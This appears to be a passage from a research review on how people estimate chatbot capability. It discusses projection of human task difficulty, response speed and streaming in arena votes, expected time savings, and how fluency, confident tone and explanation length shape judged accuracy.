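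Even with Morgan, most participants made the choice that someone who judged AI entirely by what humans find hard would never settle on. People can evidently learn where an AI is strong when tasks are colour-coded and they get immediate feedback, which chatbot users rarely get. Using AI too much also reduced success less than using it too little in this experiment. Over equal numbers of both kinds of problem, the best choice succeeds 72% of the time, using AI for everything 66%, and using no AI about 51%.

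### Odd errors from a parenting chatbot

People may project onto AI their sense of similarity as well as their sense of difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey finds the stored question closest to the user's and displays its staff-checked answer, so its errors are mostly good answers to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, one wrong answer might explain where to install the seat, and another might compare brands of baby food. Both are useless, but a human adviser could more easily make the first mistake.

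The researchers selected five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, Dewey misunderstood the same question in two different ways. Parents had rated the two answers equally useless, but thought a reasonable person was much more likely to make one of the mistakes than the other. In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three helpful answers and then two useless ones. Those who saw the odder mistakes lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than those who saw the understandable ones. They were also 39% to 49% less likely to choose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of them used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group. The result on later use is fragile because those percentages represent only about six and 15 people.

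The study tests the theory in a setting closer to everyday use, and its outcomes include a choice with real consequences. It shows that people treat the oddness of an error as evidence about how often a chatbot will fail. But a difference between two groups does not show that the more pessimistic group was less accurate. Dreyfuss and Raux think it was misled, because users rate a large majority of Dewey's answers as very useful even though it makes odd mistakes.

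### Why a stronger model can do worse

The maths experiments covered one subject, but Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise across many subjects. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

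For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates at all, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change them. The lack of revision counts against the idea that people credit AI with one general ability. The program predicted that seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom would not affect what people expected of its arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux reply that people assume a single ability only within a domain, and see mathematics as closer to physics than to literature. Other examples fit projection well. A right answer to a basic question about colour would barely change expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would.

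Vafa and colleagues give an example of how this can make a better model worse in practice. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Another answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally taught first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees the first model fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic, and get 100% right. A user who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and get only two thirds right if the subjects are equally common. That user still gets more right answers in total, and is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* similarly argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively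 if users can't tell where it is unreliable.

There is less evidence that this happens with real models. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models by how well people's likely expectations matched the models' answers, and gave wrong answers more weight when the stakes were higher. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, for a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence. For a user who required 99% confidence, it had the worst score, 0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model.

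At the 99% setting, one wrong answer counts as much as 99 right ones. The researchers also divided each score by the total weight of the model's right and wrong answers, so making fewer errors barely raises a model's score. The score is roughly the average doubt people would have about the questions a model gets wrong, which is a little under 40% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. People would doubt GPT-4 slightly less on the questions it gets wrong, but they would not necessarily encounter more errors than with Alpaca. The expectations also came from BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, rather than from people choosing tasks for GPT-4. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can do worse in use, but these scores do not establish that GPT-4 did.

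### Do people still generalise this way?

Experiments from late 2025 and 2026 test parts of the theory, though none of those discussed here repeats the maths study with a newer model. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined the assumption that people see an AI as having a single ability. Its 240 participants used what appeared to be one AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted the answers so that accuracy differed between the tasks. Participants partly carried over their estimates of the system's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

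People therefore carry over part of what they have learned, even between tasks that have little in common. Biswas and colleagues treat starting fresh on each task as the rational standard, but this seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task may well be good at others. They also found that people revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule implies. At that rate, failing the easy task in the earlier example would lower the belief that the system is able from 50% to about 32%, instead of to 14%.

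Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures and told them the sequences came from an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A good record raised expectations most when people believed the forecaster was human. This fits the flatter slope for ChatGPT in the maths study. People apply some of their usual reasoning about humans to AI, but less strongly. Anthis and colleagues did not detect an effect of how hard tasks are for humans in the bids they collected for a diagram tool.

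### Does human difficulty now predict AI difficulty?

Projection misleads people only where human difficulty is a poor guide to what AI can do. For software work it is a good guide, and a manager who expected AI to struggle more with longer programming jobs was right. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard tasks were for AI purely from which models had solved them. They compared these estimates with how long 170 of the tasks, collected by METR, took people with relevant expertise. A straight line between AI difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern in 2025 models: those that succeeded half the time on tasks of two and a half hours succeeded less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks.

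These tasks ranged from single steps on a computer to research engineering, and a strong relationship is easier to find over such a wide range than among exam questions that all take a few minutes. On mathematics problems with human difficulty ratings, *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.52 between rated difficulty and the average accuracy of models. A correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy fell with every increase in rated difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found weaker relationships for 21 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on four exams with results from real students. In the table below, a correlation of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for models and students.

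| Exam | Correlation between student and AI difficulty | Questions in students' hardest third that over 90% of models solved | Questions in students' easiest third that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

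The mismatch is almost entirely in one direction. Models solved many questions that students found hard, but hardly ever failed as a group on those that students found easy. The correlation for the medical exam is so low partly because nearly all the models solved the same three quarters of the questions, which leaves little variation to explain. GPT-5 scored between 92% and 98% on each of the four exams. People who expect a model this accurate to do worse on hard questions will underestimate it on those, and they can hardly overestimate it on easy ones. So on written exams, projection now mainly makes people underestimate AI, as the underrating view describes.

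Some visual tasks produce the opposite error. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 17 kinds of task that require looking over a picture carefully, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Anyone who expected these models to do about as well as people would have overestimated them by more than 80 points. Each task had only five items, so the scores are imprecise, and they will not stay current because newer models have come out since the test in mid-2026. The models also succeeded on largely different items, so a user who learns one model's gaps may have to start again with the next.

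Human difficulty can also be a misleading guide to what AI can do because people and models fail for different reasons. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI marking of pupils' short answers, found no reliable link between how much human markers disagree and how poorly AI performs. Human markers disagree when an answer or a marking scheme is ambiguous, while models often make mistakes because of children's spelling or the wording of the prompt. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers a broader explanation. A person who can do something difficult usually also notices when an approach isn't working and tries another, but a model may lack that habit. For example, a model might keep proposing impossible chess positions even though it could write a few lines of code to check them.

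Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection a bias. Someone new to an AI system can use human difficulty to make a first guess about any task. Judging the system by its past performance on each kind of task would avoid the errors of projection, but it would take far more evidence and might delay useful adoption. The better method depends on how closely human and AI difficulty match, which a new user usually doesn't know. People can manage without the human comparison once they know a tool's strengths. Anthis and colleagues give the example of calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic and can't use language, but are easy to predict. A chatbot's irregular mix of strengths and weaknesses is harder to learn.

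## Does a fast answer make AI seem more capable or less?

Researchers disagree about how a chatbot's response speed affects people's opinion of its answer. Users notice the speed before they read the answer. Speed also varies more than it used to, because reasoning models take longer to reply, while some services store old answers and return them immediately when someone repeats a question.

A fast answer might make an AI seem more competent, much as a quick decision can make a person seem confident. The designers of Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena, thought that visitors might see faster answers as more fluent or reliable. But people tend to rate a painting more highly if they hear that the artist spent longer on it, so a slow answer might suggest more thought. People might also give credit for work they can see, and streaming lets them watch the answer take shape. Or they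 might judge only the text. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested these ideas in two situations where they predict different results.

| Idea | The same answer appears all at once instead of streaming | A streaming answer takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed signals competence | People like it at least as much | People like it less |
| Delay signals thought | People like it less | People like it more |
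| Visible work earns credit | People like it less | No difference |
| Only the text counts | No difference | No difference |

### Visible work on a travel website

The idea that people give credit for visible work is older than chatbots. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) named the effect and tested it with 266 people, who searched for flights on a mock travel website that gave everyone identical results. Some people saw only a progress bar while they waited. Others also saw a changing list of the sites the service was searching, and they rated the service higher, at 5.4 rather than 5.0 on a seven-point scale.

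In a second experiment, people tried one site that returned results instantly and another that made them wait, then chose between them. When the slow site showed the work it was doing, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, the figures were 42% and 23%.

Seeing the work affected people's ratings more than the amount of work did. Ratings did not reliably rise when the service searched 36 sites rather than three, and they tended to fall as waits got longer. Buell and Norton's analysis suggests that people valued the service more because they felt grateful for the effort. The ratings combined quality with willingness to use the service and pay for it, so the experiments don't show that people thought the results were more accurate.

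### Slow predictions from algorithms

In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) asked participants to imagine consulting either a colleague or an algorithm about, for example, future sales of a product. Participants read that each prediction had come "immediately" or "after a long pause", or something similar, and rated its accuracy on a seven-point scale. In a study of 486 people, slow predictions were rated much more accurate than fast ones when they came from a human (4.85 versus 3.34 on average), but slightly less accurate when they came from an algorithm (4.69 versus 4.91).

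Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. But about four in five considered forecasting difficult for a human, and about four in five considered it easy for an algorithm, so they may have seen no reason why extra effort should improve the algorithm's forecast. (On this task, most people evidently did not engage in human projection.)

If this explanation is right, a delay should make an algorithm seem more capable on a task that people think is hard for it. Efendić and colleagues tested this in two studies of 100 people each. They described some predictions as easy, because nine or ten pieces of information were available, and others as very difficult, because only one or two were. On the difficult predictions, slow answers seemed more accurate than fast ones when human and algorithmic predictions were combined, but for algorithms alone speed had no significant effect in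 either study. It remains unclear whether a slow answer ever makes an algorithm seem more capable.

Participants in these studies read about the speed instead of experiencing a wait, and they saw at most a short prediction rather than a written answer. The effect did grow with repetition, though. In one study, 236 people rated an algorithm's forecasts for 12 football matches. Some read that every forecast had come quickly, and others read that every one had come slowly. The slow group rated the first forecast 0.44 points lower than the fast group did, and the last one 0.78 points lower.

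### A pause before the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants use GPT-4o either to create something, such as a slogan, or to get advice, for example on a draft email to a friend. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest followed at a fixed pace.

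Participants rated the answers once, after three tasks. On a seven-point scale, thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 in the two-second group, 6.09 in the nine-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. Usefulness was higher in the nine-second group than in the two-second group (6.44 against 6.19). Neither trust nor the number of prompts people wrote differed reliably between the groups.

Of the 140 people who said they noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem, such as a poor connection.

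Felicia Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that a designer who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Her experiment gives this only limited support. The differences were about a third of a point or less, participants had no deadline, and they didn't trust answers more when the answers seemed more thoughtful. The researchers also didn't ask participants how many answers they thought were right.

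Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, raise the possibility of slowing an algorithm down when it helps someone make an important decision, such as whether to consider a prisoner for parole. The aim would be to help people judge the algorithm's accuracy better, rather than to make them rate it more highly.

### The same answer, streamed or all at once

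A cost-saving measure at Compar:IA accidentally created a much larger experiment. From March 2026, if a visitor typed a prompt that one of the two competing models had recently answered, the site randomly either asked that model again or replayed a stored answer. New answers streamed onto the screen and took a median of 4.3 seconds. The developers wanted replays to look like new answers, but a bug shortened the pauses in them, and the median replay took 0.3 seconds.

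Visitors strongly preferred the answers that streamed. Excluding ties, a replayed answer beat a new one only 22% of the time. After adjusting for the prompt and the pair of models, Chen and colleagues estimate that a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, plus or minus about nine. This counts against the idea that only the text matters, and it is the opposite of what the arena's designers expected.

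Differences in wording can't explain the gap. For 265 stored texts, some visitors watched the text stream before voting, while others saw it appear all at once. Excluding ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Unlike in the main comparison, visitors weren't randomly assigned a version, but the two results are very close. Visitors could also give reasons for their votes. When the same text appeared at once, they chose "complete" 23 points less often, "superficial" 12 points more often and "incorrect" 7 points more often.

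Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Stored answers can be out of date, for instance when someone asks for today's date, but excluding time-sensitive prompts barely changed the estimate (24.7 points). Replays also did not change how often people voted. Visitors could also give individual answers a thumbs-up, and they did so for 5.6% of answers when both were new. The thumbs-up rate for replays was 3.0 points lower beside a new answer and 1.4 points lower beside another replay. People therefore liked replays less even when neither answer was streaming, but the difference was larger when the other answer was.

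The prompts limit how far this result extends. Only repeated prompts could trigger a replay, and ten of them account for 62% of the answers in the analysis. Many were short questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and the site is popular in schools. People with long, unusual questions of their own might care less about how the answer appears.

It is also unclear why streaming helps. People may give the AI credit for the work they see, as on the travel website, or they may find text easier to follow when it arrives gradually. The loss from a replay looked larger for long answers (48 points) than for short ones (19 points), which fits the second explanation, but these estimates are too imprecise to settle the question. Chen and colleagues suggest telling some readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. That should weaken the effect if people are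 giving credit for effort, but not if streaming makes reading easier.

### Why a vote is not an estimate of capability

A vote records only which of two answers someone preferred, not how much or why, so the votes don't establish that visitors thought the streamed answers were more likely to be right. Suppose visitors ask for the capital of France and are certain that both answers are correct. If streaming makes one answer slightly more pleasant to read, they may all vote for it, even though they would still rate both as 100% likely to be correct. The "incorrect" labels suggest that some visitors did doubt the replayed text, but they chose the labels along with their votes and may have been justifying a preference they already had.

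Votes also can't show whether people overestimated or underestimated a model. The same words won more often in one form than in the other, so something besides the words affected the votes. But streamed answers may have received too much credit, or replayed ones too little. Chen and colleagues propose a better test, in which readers estimate how likely a specific claim is to be correct before they give an overall opinion. Researchers could then measure the error directly by comparing those estimates with the answers' known accuracy.

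If the arena happened to replay one model's answers more often than other models', that model would have lost votes even though its answers were no worse.

### Longer waits for a streaming answer

Once an answer has started streaming, taking longer to finish does not seem to make people more likely to prefer it. Chen and colleagues analysed 324,029 Compar:IA conversations in which both answers were new. Hard questions and long answers take more time, so they compared each answer's time with the usual time for that model and length. They then used only the part of the delay predicted by how slow the same model was for other visitors that day, because this congestion should be unrelated to the question. Doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by somewhere between a loss of 5.4 points and a gain of 1.4, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest loss.

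Waiting did make people less likely to continue. When the first answers took twice as long, visitors were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where waits were typically between one and two minutes. The researchers found a similar pattern, though with less consistent evidence, in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for their transcripts. For GPT-4-class models in that data, delays caused by congestion had no detectable effect.

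When both answers in an arena vote are slow, the vote can't show whether the delay makes people stop asking questions, because voters only compare the answers with each other. If people do stop, that doesn't show they think the model is less capable, since they can lose patience with a model and still think it excellent.

### How far the findings agree

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers varied different things. Compar:IA's replays removed the streaming, and congestion slowed the whole answer. Both results fit the idea that people give credit for visible work, or for readable text, but not for extra time. Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, and all their groups then watched the text stream at the same pace, so visible work can't explain why a nine-second delay did better than a two-second one. Delay does seem to have signalled thought here, but only slightly,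 and 20 seconds did no better than nine.

The forecasting studies are harder to reconcile with the arena results. According to Efendić and colleagues, a delay on an easy task should not make a machine seem more capable, and may make it seem less so. Yet visitors to the arena preferred the slower version of an answer even when the task seemed very easy for a chatbot, such as naming the capital of France. One likely reason is that people in the forecasting studies had nothing to watch and little to read, so they may have suspected that the algorithm was struggling when it paused, whereas a chatbot's user can see the answer taking shape. An experiment that varied both the task and the display could test this.

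A service would probably make a better impression by displaying its text at a readable pace than by making people wait for it.

### How much time do people expect AI to save?

People can also misjudge how much time an AI system will save them, as the programmers in METR's trial did. Two papers from 2026 study this on very simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or finding a spelling mistake. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,237 people, and *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports on 2,691. Both studies come from the same team and use GPT-4o, nearly the same design and many of the same tasks, so it is safest to treat them as one project rather than as independent confirmation.

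In the larger paper, one sample of people predicted how long each task would take, and another did the tasks either alone or with AI. The average times per task were as follows.

| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99 seconds | 43 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Actual | 94 seconds | 86 seconds | 8 seconds |

Participants were about right on how long they would need alone, but they expected work with AI to take half as long as it did. AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time overall, and it made people ten seconds slower on the easier half of the tasks. When participants imagined help from a highly intelligent person instead, they expected to save only about 11 seconds.

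The model's speed had little to do with the disappointing results. In the smaller study, GPT-4o took less than three seconds to reply. In the larger one, people spent 49 seconds writing the prompt and 38 seconds dealing with the reply, so even an instant model would have saved very little extra time. The worst case was a problem in the smaller study that asked people to construct a logical argument with the same form as an example. People predicted that AI would save them more than two minutes on it, but it added almost two minutes because GPT-4o's explanations were long and hard to follow. One participant called the reply "a bit abstruse" and asked for a simpler version.

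A fast reply may lead people to overlook their own share of the work. Neither paper can confirm this, because the researchers did not vary the model's speed. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that people confuse ease with speed. Using AI lowered reported effort by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale but saved little time.

Using AI briefly did not correct the error. In an experiment with 592 people, some had to use AI for two tasks and others had to do them alone. Participants then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had already used it chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and they were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The difference in use may partly reflect people's tendency to stick with what they have just been doing. Participants in general did agree that working alone was faster on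 such easy tasks, and doing the tasks may have taught them this.

Like the programmers' error, this mistake is about working with a tool, not about what the tool can do. Its size depends on the tool, because people would have much less prompting to do with an assistant that could read the task from the screen. Even with a chat box, AI saved almost a minute and a half on writing a five-sentence product review, so people who expected it to save time on that task were right.

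## Do fluent wording and a confident tone inflate judged accuracy?

People tend to believe what they find easy to read. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency". This ease is some evidence of truth, because a claim that we have met before, or that fits what we know, is usually easier to take in. But short words and a clear layout also make a claim easier to take in, without making it more likely to be true.

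The effect also appears in video. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), people who watched a clear video found it easier to process and rated its message as more credible than people who watched a less clear version (6.2 versus 5.8 on a seven-point scale). However, 126 viewers of the less clear version thought someone had digitally altered it, compared with 22 viewers of the clear one, so suspicion may explain part of the difference. Similarly, a chatbot's clumsy answer might put readers off because it suggests a fault rather than because it takes effort to read.

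In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people gave fluent but false AI text an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper calls this a "Fluency Trap". The ratings show that people failed to tell the false text from the true, but showing that fluency misled them would require comparing the false text with a clumsily worded version of the same falsehoods.

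A confident tone is a separate trait from fluency. "I'm not sure that the answer is Paris" is about as easy to read as "I'm sure that the answer is Paris". The effect of length is also hard to isolate, because longer answers usually contain more reasons as well as more words.

### Why good writing is better evidence about people

Fluent writing is better evidence of knowledge in a person than in a model, partly because people have to work to write well, and that work is more worthwhile for some people than for others.

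Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers submit a price and a short written proposal. Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more closely tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the price by $26, in a sample where prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay more for tailoring because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

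Once workers had language models, tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, workers tended to have spent less time on the better tailored ones. To estimate what employers lose without this signal, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market from before language models, but with no written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

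Employers seem to have noticed the change, because the premium they would pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply. People can apparently stop rewarding polished writing when it stops being informative, at least if they bear the consequences of their mistakes and find out whether the job gets done. Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so they may adjust more slowly.

Scientific writing has changed in a similar way. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of abstracts to estimate which preprints were written with AI help. More complex writing went with a lower chance of publication among the AI-assisted preprints, but a higher chance among the rest. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. These are correlations, and the method misses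 authors who heavily edit AI text. Complex prose is also harder to read, so the finding concerns polish as a sign of expertise rather than processing fluency.

In both cases a person was still responsible for the work. When a chatbot answers alone, there is even less reason to treat polished wording as a sign of care, because the chatbot can produce it as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

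### Longer explanations from the same model

Steyvers and colleagues had readers judge the same answers with different explanations, which let them separate the effects of length and tone from accuracy. The paper's calibration gap is the difference between how closely readers' estimates and the model's internal probabilities match actual accuracy. Its discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a model gives its answer a probability of 46%, while a reader who sees its confident explanation estimates 95%.

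For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". A first group of 122 people then judged ordinary explanations. As described earlier, they overestimated the model's accuracy and had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

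Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and stated certainty. The researchers had told the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one had 34, and an answer with only a statement of certainty had about nine. Each person judged 40 questions in a mixture of styles.

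Readers' estimates of accuracy rose with each step in stated certainty for all three models. They also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations didn't help readers spot wrong answers. Readers' discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

In these experiments, detailed reasons did not make an answer more likely to be right, because the model could supply plausible reasons for right and wrong answers alike. A reader who knows little physics might reasonably expect otherwise. The experiments are good evidence that length can raise judged accuracy without justification, although the models are old and the questions had short, definite answers.

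Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models explain doubtful answers so firmly. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has committed to an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer, much as people convince themselves that a choice they have made was right.

### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

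A model's tone would help readers if it sounded unsure only when the model was likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated how much by simulation. They filtered the judgements they had already collected, keeping only those in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability: "not sure" for low probabilities, "somewhat sure" for middling ones and "sure" for high ones. In this subset, both gaps narrowed for all three models.

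Putting hedges on answers with low internal probabilities was almost bound to improve readers' estimates, because those answers are wrong more often and readers lower their estimates when they see "not sure". The simulation shows that readers would respond sensibly to well-placed hedges, but not how they would respond to a model that consistently placed its hedges this way. They might learn to give the hedges more weight than they did in the experiment, where the wording was unrelated to accuracy.

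Better estimates of accuracy also didn't help readers give better answers of their own. Readers could tell which answers to doubt, but didn't know enough to replace them.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in a task that people worked through in turns with an AI partner. When the researchers hedged only the turns where the AI was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns barely changed. However, hedges can help only to the extent that the model can identify its own mistakes. In another condition, the researchers placed hedges based on the AI's measured uncertainty, which flagged 29 wrong turns but also 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the flagged errors and about 18 points on correct turns, and neither drop was statistically reliable.

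Hedges can also disappear before a reader sees the text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), text that passed repeatedly from one AI to another became more assertive, and readers found the result more credible than the hedged original. Text that was assertive from the start also gained credibility, so both the missing hedges and the general polish probably contributed. Readers' intentions to act on the information changed less than their opinion of it.

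### Length and style in preference votes

Chatbot arenas, where people vote for the answer they prefer, provide much larger samples, but the votes aren't estimates of accuracy. Longer answers with more formatting tend to win. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, reported in *Does style matter?* (2024) that its ranking changed when it adjusted for length and formatting.

The adjustment works by giving style its own term in the formula that turns votes into ratings:

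log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + weight × (style of A − style of B)

Each feature, such as length or the number of headings, gets its own weight based on the votes. If people vote for longer answers even when they come from weaker models, length gets a positive weight, and the adjustment lowers the ratings of models that write long answers. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, length had a weight of 0.238 and headings 0.029. After a further adjustment for emotional tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Those models are now old, but *RSI Arena* (2026) still found that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. Adjusted ratings became the default on Arena's leaderboard in May 2025.

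*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a particular model's reputation can't explain these preferences, because the answers are anonymous. Some voters may not read closely. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, warns that people may go by length, tone or formatting instead.

But users probably vote partly for quality that an expert would also recognise. In *Search Arena* (2025), which compares models that search the web, experts agreed with users' choices in 68% of a sample of 100 votes, leaving out ties. Chance agreement would have been 50%.

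### Translations that read well but lose content

Translation tests more directly whether readers prefer smooth text to accurate text, because they can compare the translation with the original. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) told 306 people that a system called TransLingo had translated English passages into Chinese and back. The researchers had actually prepared two English versions in advance. One was ChatGPT's easy-to-read paraphrase of the original. In the other, a researcher had restored content that the paraphrase had simplified or left out.

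The paraphrases lost much of the original wording. On a scale where 1 means the same set of content words, overlap with the original was 0.38 for paraphrases of simple stories and 0.71 for the restored versions. For difficult passages from Marcus Aurelius, it was 0.14 and 0.45. Participants saw the original beside the result and rated the translation on a seven-point scale.

Participants rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher for the simple stories, but rated the two versions practically the same for the difficult passages. People evidently valued the missing content when they understood the original well enough to notice the omission. Ratings of the system's intelligence and trust in its performance followed a similar pattern.

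People didn't favour the paraphrase on either the stories or the difficult passages. If ease of reading had dominated their judgements, they should have favoured it, especially on the difficult passages. The danger here was that people failed to penalise lost content, not that they actively preferred the smoother text. Both versions were fairly readable, though, so the paraphrase's advantage may have been too small to matter. The evidence is also weaker because the researchers tested the two versions in separate periods rather than assigning them at random, and because the difficult passages differed from the stories in subject and style as well as difficulty.

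Martindale and Carpuat, cited by Mao and colleagues, found that users reacted strongly to clumsy machine translations but much less to fluent ones that left out part of the meaning.

### When well-written advice is wrong

A model's explanations can make people more confident that they understand it without improving their understanding much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they saw the model's explanations of its earlier answers, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. These numbers are rough because the sample was so small.

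Explanations can also hide information that people would otherwise have used. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only an AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Those who also read an explanation followed the AI more often overall but were worse at telling its good predictions from its bad ones, so their decisions were no more accurate. Fewer of the people who read persuasive explanations outperformed the AI.

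Length does not always have the effect that Steyvers and colleagues found. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants did best with medium-length answers, and gave the correct response 81% of the time when a medium-length answer was right. When the model was wrong, they gave the correct response between about 25% and 54% of the time, depending on length. These figures measure how well people decided, not how accurate they thought the model was. A long answer might make readers more confident and also give them more chances to find a mistake.

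*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who were unsure how to solve a problem were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a brief account of its sources.

The evidence on tone is mixed. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement, worded hesitantly, neutrally or confidently. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording cut the odds that a reader would report an error in the reasoning by about 39%, so someone with an even chance of reporting an error would do so 38% of the time. Confident wording did not change how much people agreed with the judgement or trusted the system. Readers also reported errors in about 16% of the explanations whose reasoning was sound, so a confident tone may have made them less willing to object rather than worse at noticing mistakes.

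In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 participants how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also changed beliefs, but were less likely to make people switch sides. After hesitant responses, people more often moved away from the AI's position, partly because some had misread it.

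### Humans and machines that behave identically

People can also think that a machine is confident when it has written nothing. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) showed this in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, using seven experiments with 52 to 113 people each. In most of them, participants watched a series of choices and rated how confident the chooser had been in each one, from 0 to 100. They believed that they were watching a person in some trials and a machine in others, but the researchers had matched the behaviour of the two.

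| What participants watched | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern, with human-like timing | 54 | 46 |
| Finding a faint pattern, with fast, regular timing | 64 | 52 |
| The same, with the machine described as an algorithm and not pictured | 57 | 48 |
| Choosing which of two countries has more (or fewer) people | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

Participants also rated quick choices as more confident than slow ones, and in most of the experiments they rated correct choices as more confident than wrong ones. They rated confidence higher on easier trials when the choice was correct, but slightly lower when it was wrong. People's confidence in their own choices follows the same pattern, presumably because they tend to realise when they have made a mistake on something easy.

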